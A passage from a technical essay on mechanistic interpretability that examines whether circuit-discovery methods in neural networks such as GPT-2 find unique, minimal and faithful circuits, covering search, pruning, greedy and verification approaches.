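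For each of these circuits, they also listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

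Larger networks can't be searched completely, so Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which are very narrow. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can be combined with each of the ones they found.

These counts include circuits of every size the search covered, so many of the 85 may be the same circuit with different surplus parts. The counts alone don't show that several circuits tie for the smallest. But Méloux and colleagues report that they could not use sparsity to single out one explanation in their experiments. They ask whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation.

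In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 using DiscoGP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep and sets the others to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On name completion, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. The paper calls this close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On Docstring and several grammar tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

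Twenty such searches on name completion used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But they also report that running only those 11 edges gives the right name more than 90% of the time. The full circuits average about 930 edges and are right 99.6% of the time. The other edges therefore add less than ten points of accuracy, and the low overlap is mostly among them. Many different circuits can pass the same test, but these circuits are far larger than necessary if slightly lower accuracy is acceptable.

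An exhaustive search within the 11 edges then found a circuit of just three, which is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In the original hand analysis of this task, head 10.7 was a negative name mover, which *lowers* the score of the right name. The circuit may work by counting names. The head's query and key inputs are set to zero, so it attends to all positions equally. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it lowers the wrong name's score twice, because that name appears twice in the prompt. The full model is unlikely to work this way, since its heads can attend to some positions more than others. If this explanation is right, a search for the smallest circuit with 85% accuracy would favour a mechanism that works only under ablation.

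The full model doesn't need this route, since deleting any one of the three edges leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Deleting any two lowers it to about 31%, which is puzzling because the edges form a chain that the first deletion already breaks. When DiscoGP could not use the three edges, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it found good ones for each of the two possible name orders separately.

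Other methods also return varying circuits. When only the order in which ACDC tests the heads of a layer was changed, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. With Edge Pruning, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34% when the loss was KL divergence, but by only 6.4% when it measured just the choice of answer. KL divergence is stricter because it requires matching the full distribution, and here it allowed less variation between circuits.

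Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the size of the network, so many different sets of edges must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, these sets also produce the same answer. This makes alternative faithful circuits likely in a large network, but the argument is weaker for the smallest faithful circuits, because there are far fewer small sets of edges.

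### Different circuits, one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. It found different ACDC circuits for copying common and rare tokens, but the edges found only with rare tokens improved performance across all frequency bands. If the model used separate mechanisms, those edges should have helped mainly with rare tokens. Exchanging internal activations between bands also showed that the circuits' representations were interchangeable. The paper calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization", and the same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement.

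This negative result could mean that the tests are too weak to detect a difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. On the copying task, however, the tests could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

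The result also depends on how researchers run the circuit. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, not just the edges the method chose. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Mahale replies that the name-completion circuits in the multiplicity study are not interchangeable. They have similar success rates but often succeed on different prompts. Two of them are both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa is 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

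This reply is weaker than it looks from the number alone, because many of the circuits barely work. A third have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits are right about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Such circuits can be expected to fail on different prompts, so their failures are not evidence about faithful circuits. The most accurate circuits, which reach 95% accuracy, agree on 92% of prompts. Kappa is below 0.05 even for these, so their rare errors do seem to fall on different prompts.

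The two findings are also compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies the input tokens and keeps the ablation, the metric and each model's threshold fixed, while Mahale varies the analysis. Circuits found by one procedure may well be interchangeable even if circuits found by different procedures are not.

### When the optimum is not unique

In some networks, several circuits tie for the smallest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with two pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. The pathways are equally faithful and equally small, so neither criterion distinguishes them. Swapping them leaves the model unchanged, so any rule that doesn't favour one in advance will rate them equally.

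The simplest case is an OR gate with two identical inputs, A and B, where {A} and {B} tie for the smallest faithful circuit. A perfect optimizer would return one of them, depending on something arbitrary such as the order of the units.

The paper proposes also testing whether the explanation predicts what happens when we intervene on single components. If both units are active and we switch off A in the full network, the output stays at 1, as {B} predicts, but {A} predicts 0. If we switch off B instead, the output also stays at 1, as {A} predicts, but {B} predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts both results. This stricter test gives a unique answer, but, as with Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness, that answer is not the smallest faithful circuit.

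Even if thousands of circuits tie for the smallest, the minimum size is a single number, so we can still ask how much larger a heuristic's circuit is. But finding a circuit of the minimum size would not justify calling it the model's mechanism, since an equally small circuit might use entirely different components. A search that returns only one circuit can't show whether such alternatives exist.

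## Can other methods come closer to the optimum, or prove how close they are?

A better search might find a circuit closer to the minimum size, and a proof might bound how far a given circuit can be from that minimum. ACDC and edge attribution patching replace the intended problem with an easier one, based on single deletions or sums of scores. Another approach keeps the intended loss but lets an edge be partly in the circuit, so that gradient descent can search for the circuit.

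### Training a mask on the intended loss

Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, gives each component a trainable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, does this for edges. The network's weights stay fixed, and component i receives the input

sum over j of [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) y′_j],

where z_ji is the mask of the edge j → i. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one, and 0.7 mixes 70% of the first with 30% of the second. The output varies smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can adjust all 32,491 of them at once. Each step depends on the current state of all the other edges, whereas EAP scores every edge in the full network.

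The training loss is

KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the current sparsity and t is a target that rises during training. Gradient descent lowers this loss by changing the masks, while gradient *ascent* adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, which increases the penalty as long as the circuit is too large. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting t above 1, although no circuit can leave out more than all of its edges. The target therefore influences the size of the circuit but doesn't guarantee it.

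The final circuit must either include or exclude each edge. During training, the method draws each mask at random from a distribution with a trainable centre. It stretches the range of possible values to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so some masks land exactly on 0 or 1. After training, it rounds the masks at a threshold such as 0.5. Nodes have masks too, and the method keeps an edge only if it also keeps the node the edge starts from. Without node masks, training had difficulty reaching high sparsity.

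Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on name completion with 30 sentence templates, at a sparsity of about 96.6%, which leaves roughly 1,100 edges. The losses are KL divergences on separate test prompts.

| Method | Loss, 200 prompts | Time | Loss, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

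These results bound the optimality gap. KL divergence can't be negative, so the first Edge Pruning circuit is at most 0.25 worse than the best circuit of its size. ACDC's circuit is at least about 0.67 worse than the best, because a circuit of nearly the same size has a loss of 0.25.

Edge Pruning matched the loss of a 1,040-edge ACDC circuit (96.8% sparsity) using only about 390 edges (98.8% sparsity), so ACDC's circuit was at least 2.65 times as large as necessary for its loss. Edge Pruning's advantage was much smaller on name completion with a single template and on choosing between "he" and "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the approximations in ACDC and EAP are good enough for such simple tasks.

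They also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt also gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with the model's 89.25%. The two circuits share 653 edges, which alone are right 72.5% of the time on the instruction-only prompts. The other 388 edges of the first circuit add less than seven points, so a much smaller circuit would do if slightly lower accuracy were acceptable.

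### Why a trained mask carries no guarantee

The network with 50 cancelling pairs shows two things that can go wrong. It has 51 units that output x and 50 that output −x. The loss is the average squared error under zero ablation, plus a small penalty λ for each unit of mask.

If the masks are not random, this problem is convex, so every local minimum is a best solution. Gradient descent sets the masks of the 50 negative units to 0. The 51 positive units are interchangeable, so if their masks start out equal, each ends at about 0.02. The sum of the masks, about 1, is a correct estimate of how many units are needed, but rounding at 0.5 removes every unit.

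Suppose that each unit is either entirely present, with some probability, or entirely absent, and training adjusts the probabilities. The expected loss is linear in each probability separately, so at least one optimum has only probabilities of 0 and 1 and needs no rounding. However, this problem has the same minimum as the original one, so it is no easier to solve, and gradient descent can get stuck. At the full network, slightly lowering one unit's probability raises the expected loss at a rate equal to the increase in loss from removing that unit, and lowers the penalty at the rate λ. Gradient descent therefore lowers the probability only if that increase is less than λ, which is the same comparison ACDC makes with its threshold τ. In the 101-unit network, removing any one unit raises the loss by 1/3, so for any λ below 1/3, training that starts from the full network keeps every unit.

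Edge Pruning's random masks fall between these two cases. Its rising penalty would eventually push the masks away from the full network, but no theorem establishes which units would survive. In a transformer, the loss is not convex in the masks, and a finished run doesn't show whether a lower minimum exists. Bhaskar and colleagues report that different random starts produce circuits of very similar size and faithfulness. But circuits with similar scores can still contain different edges, as the low overlap between some Edge Pruning circuits showed.

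Results from the hybrid method of Gu and colleagues weakly suggest that Edge Pruning misses the optimum. Edge Pruning reached a loss of 0.188 when restricted to a shortlist of edges from EAP, compared with 0.190 on the whole graph. The whole graph includes every circuit in the shortlist, so a perfect optimizer would do at least as well there. However, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

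### Adding the most useful element first

A simple greedy search does have a guarantee under certain conditions. Let V(C) be the value of a circuit, such as the share of the model's performance it recovers, with a value of 0 for the empty circuit. The search starts from the empty circuit and adds the element that raises V the most, k times in total. The guarantee requires two properties:

- V is *monotone*, so adding an element never lowers it.
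- V is *submodular*, so the gain from adding an element never increases as the circuit grows. This is also called diminishing returns.

The greedy circuit then has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value that any k elements can achieve. Suppose the best circuit of k elements has value 1 and the current circuit has value v. Adding all the elements of the best circuit to the current one would raise its value by at least 1 − v, because V is monotone. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each element separately sum to at least that much, so at least one of them must raise the value by (1 − v)/k or more. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is below 1/e, or about 37%.

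Continuing the greedy search for 3k steps leaves less than 5% of the gap, which also limits how large the circuit needs to be. For example, if the smallest circuit with a value of 1 has 50 elements, the greedy search reaches 0.95 with at most 150.

According to *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018), the 63% bound is tight in general but improves if V is close to linear. If c is the curvature, a measure of V's non-linearity, the bound is (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is 79% for c = 0.5 and approaches 100% as c approaches 0. At zero curvature, the effects of the elements are additive, as EAP assumes.

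Whether a network has diminishing returns depends on how its components combine. If components A and B feed an OR gate, the first one added raises the value from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so returns diminish. If they feed an AND gate, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so returns increase. Suppose the network with the AND gate also has two other components that contribute 0.01 each, and we may choose only two components. Greedy search picks the two small contributors for a total of 0.02, while A and B together would give 1. Shrinking the small contributions brings the ratio of the greedy total to the best total as close to zero as we like.

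Components in a chain depend on each other like the inputs of an AND gate, so adding one may do nothing without the others. The problem is extreme when the elements are edges and everything outside the circuit is corrupted. An edge from a head to the output has no effect if all of the head's inputs are corrupted, and neither does an edge into a head whose output can't reach the model's output through the circuit. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, only the direct one from the embedding to the output can have any effect when added to an empty circuit. Whole heads are more suitable elements, because a single head can read the embedding and write straight to the output.

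If V instead measures the damage from ablating a set of components in the full network, OR gates have increasing returns and AND gates have diminishing returns. Ablating one input of an OR gate has no effect unless the other is ablated too. Similarly, ablating the backup heads in GPT-2 Small does more damage once the name movers have been ablated.

Researchers have used greedy selection anyway. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used it to choose attention heads and neurons that contribute to gender bias, while acknowledging that its objectives don't have diminishing returns. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which selects parts of prompts rather than parts of networks, has the same problem and uses a bound calculated separately for each case.

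*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* proves a guarantee under a weaker condition: the gains from adding each head in a group separately must sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them together. If V is also monotone, the greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. For the AND gate, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 1, so γ and the guaranteed fraction are both 0.

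The paper's experiments use prompts consisting of varying numbers of the symbols B and C, and measure how much these counts shift Pythia-410M's preference between two words. A set of heads scores well if ablating it removes the shift and patching it reproduces the shift. The search narrows the model's 384 heads to 48 candidates, then greedily adds as many as 12 of them to the set. The theorem does not cover this search because the score, unlike the quantity in the theorem, penalizes overshooting.

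The researchers also checked whether the score itself meets the conditions. They used pools of eight heads, which are small enough for them to find the true optimum. The table gives the results for four ways of ordering the symbols.

| Order of the symbols | Additions that lowered the score | Lowest ratio γ | Largest shortfall of the greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B first | 31% | −5.8 | 0.021 |
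| All C first | 17% | −2.6 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 28% | −4.9 | 0.027 |
| Random | 22% | −3.9 | 0.035 |

The score is not monotone. A negative ratio means that the separate gains and the joint gain had opposite signs, so the weaker condition also fails. The greedy search still came within 0.043 of the optimum every time, on a score with a maximum of 1. This is encouraging, but as the paper points out, a small shortfall among eight heads does not guarantee a small one on the full set of candidates.

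### Proving faithfulness over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers, programs that can prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a continuous region, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount. An ordinary faithfulness test covers only the inputs it is run on.

Verifiers check one network at a time, but faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of it into one larger network that gives both the same input. In the copy, they fix everything outside the circuit at its ablation value. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in the region.

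Using the same input for the model and the circuit can give a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose the model outputs x and the circuit outputs 0.9x, for x between 0 and 1. Bounding the two outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.9, which allow a difference of up to 1. With the same x in both, the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

A second version of the test varies the ablation values instead. The copy receives a fixed image, while the model can receive any image in the region and supplies the values for the copy's ablated parts. A circuit that passes is faithful for every ablation value those images can produce, so the result doesn't depend on a choice between zeros and averages.

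The experiments used small image classifiers and greedy deletion. A deletion was acceptable if the circuit stayed within the tolerance either on sampled inputs or, with the verifier, throughout the region. Each figure is an average over 100 circuits. The units are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits). For the other datasets, they are convolutional filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image.

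| Dataset | Units, sampled | Units, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits held throughout the region, because the search accepts only deletions that pass verification. More than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere close to the images used to find them. Some of these failures may be slight, because any difference above δ counts as a failure. The certified circuits are between 2% and 26% larger than the sampled ones, so the main drawback is running time. On CIFAR-10, the certified search took about 13,000 times as long.

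Circuits certified against varying ablations were about as large as those found with zero or mean ablation. On MNIST they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the certification test, depending on the dataset.

### Making faithfulness monotonic

If the test is fixed and faithfulness is monotonic, one pass of greedy deletion yields a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues make faithfulness monotonic by using a stricter test. A circuit must be faithful for every input in a region Z and every ablation value from a region Z′ that contains Z, and the possible ablations must include every combination of values that the components can take separately.

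If a circuit C passes this test, adding a component gives another faithful circuit. The added component computes its value from the current input instead of receiving an ablation value. That value was already one of the possible ablations, and C was faithful for all of them, in any combination with the values of the other ablated components.

The six-node XOR network shows why the last condition is necessary. Its nodes v1 to v6 compute x2, x1, x1, x1⊕x2, x1⊕x2 and 0, and its output is the XOR of all six. If the ablation values must all come from the same alternative input, the circuit {v1} is faithful, because the two copies of x1 still cancel, as do the two copies of x1⊕x2. Adding v2 makes the circuit unfaithful, because v2 then follows the current input while v3 follows the alternative one, so the two copies of x1 may no longer cancel.

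If the ablated nodes may instead take any combination of their values, v2 and v3 can differ, and {v1} is no longer faithful. Only v6, which is always 0, can safely be left out. This stricter test makes faithfulness monotonic, so the search is easier to analyse, but it also changes which circuit counts as the best. The smallest faithful circuit now has five nodes instead of one.

In a trained network, two neurons that process the same image usually can't take every combination of their values, so the condition on combinations is hard to meet. When it isn't met, the guarantees that depend on monotonicity don't follow.

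### A lower bound on circuit size

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no circuit below a certain size is faithful. A set of elements is a *blocking set* if removing it makes the network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must include at least one element of every blocking set. If a faithful circuit avoided a blocking set, then by monotonicity it would stay faithful after we added every other element outside that set. But the result would be the network without the blocking set, which is unfaithful by definition.

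A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set. The smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit. If we know only some of the blocking sets, the size of their smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

Take a network with three elements, a, b and c, that needs a and at least one of b and c. The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues works as follows:

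1. It removes single elements. Removing a breaks the network, but removing b or c does not, so {a} is the only blocking set so far.
2. The smallest hitting set is {a}. Every faithful circuit therefore has at least one element. The circuit {a} is not faithful, so the search continues.
3. It removes pairs that don't contain a known blocking set. The only such pair is {b, c}, and removing it breaks the network.
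4. The smallest hitting sets for {a} and {b, c} are {a, b} and {a, c}. Every faithful circuit therefore has at least two elements. The circuit {a, b} is faithful, so it is one of the smallest.

The bound is also useful for circuits found by other methods. If a greedy search returns a circuit of 20 elements and the bound is 17, the circuit has at most three more elements than necessary. This difference is the optimality gap, which can't be calculated from faithfulness scores.

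Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network with ordinary zero ablation, removing any one of the first five nodes breaks faithfulness, so the method would report a lower bound of five even though {v1} is faithful by itself.

In the experiments, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three elements. No circuit was smaller than the bound. In some runs, greedy deletion produced a circuit of exactly that size, and in others the hitting set passed verification. If the monotonicity conditions hold, no smaller circuit exists in these cases for the chosen region, ablations and tolerance. This result is much stronger than anything known about the circuits of ACDC or EAP, but it applies to small vision models, mostly at the level of whole filters. The hitting-set method was the slowest, followed by greedy deletion. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit was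 the fastest but returned larger circuits.

Finding the smallest hitting set is itself NP-complete, but solvers can often find one in practice. A larger obstacle is the number of candidate sets. A graph of 100 elements has 166,750 sets of up to three elements, and GPT-2 Small has about 5.7 trillion such sets of edges. Each set may require a run of the verifier. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

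Redundancy also weakens the bound. If a network contains four faithful circuits that share no elements, a blocking set must include at least one element from each, so it has at least four elements. A search limited to sets of three or fewer elements would find none, and the lower bound would be zero however large the four circuits are.

### A statistical guarantee for GPT-2 Small

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a different property that is much cheaper to establish. Their guarantee concerns how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts or images used to find it. The method wraps around any existing discovery algorithm:

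1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the discovery algorithm on the rest. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error.
3. Certify it as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a share τ of the runs.
4. Leave out all the remaining components, whose status is uncertain.

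Suppose p = 0.6, τ = 0.95 and a component appears in just over 95% of the runs. Replacing one example can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it, so the component still appears in more than 55% of the runs, a majority. Replacing two examples could affect up to 64% of the runs, so a majority would no longer be certain. In general, the majority is safe for up to r replacements, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. Anani and colleagues report results for values of r up to 59, which at τ = 0.95 would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

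The theorem states that a certified decision can't change within this limit, with 99.9% confidence. This seems too strong. Suppose the discovery algorithm selects an edge whenever at least one of six particular prompts remains in the dataset. If each prompt is deleted with probability p = 0.6, the edge appears in 95.3% of the runs and passes the 95% requirement. If we remove one of the six prompts beforehand, it appears in 92.2% and no longer passes. The argument guarantees that a certified edge keeps its majority, but the edge can still drop out of the certified circuit.

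Certification produced smaller circuits in GPT-2 Small when EAP-IG was the discovery algorithm. With certification, accuracy peaked at 12.9% of edges instead of 30% on name completion, and at 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. All four circuits were 100% accurate. The certified name-completion circuit still has about 4,200 edges, more than four times the average for the DiscoGP circuits, which were almost as accurate under a different ablation.

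The image results are harder to interpret, although they look more impressive. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, but Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. A circuit that does so much better than the model is also not a faithful copy of it.

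Certification takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run of EAP-IG or another base algorithm, because the 1,000 runs can share most of their computation. But stability doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful or small. For example, an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the full network would be perfectly stable.
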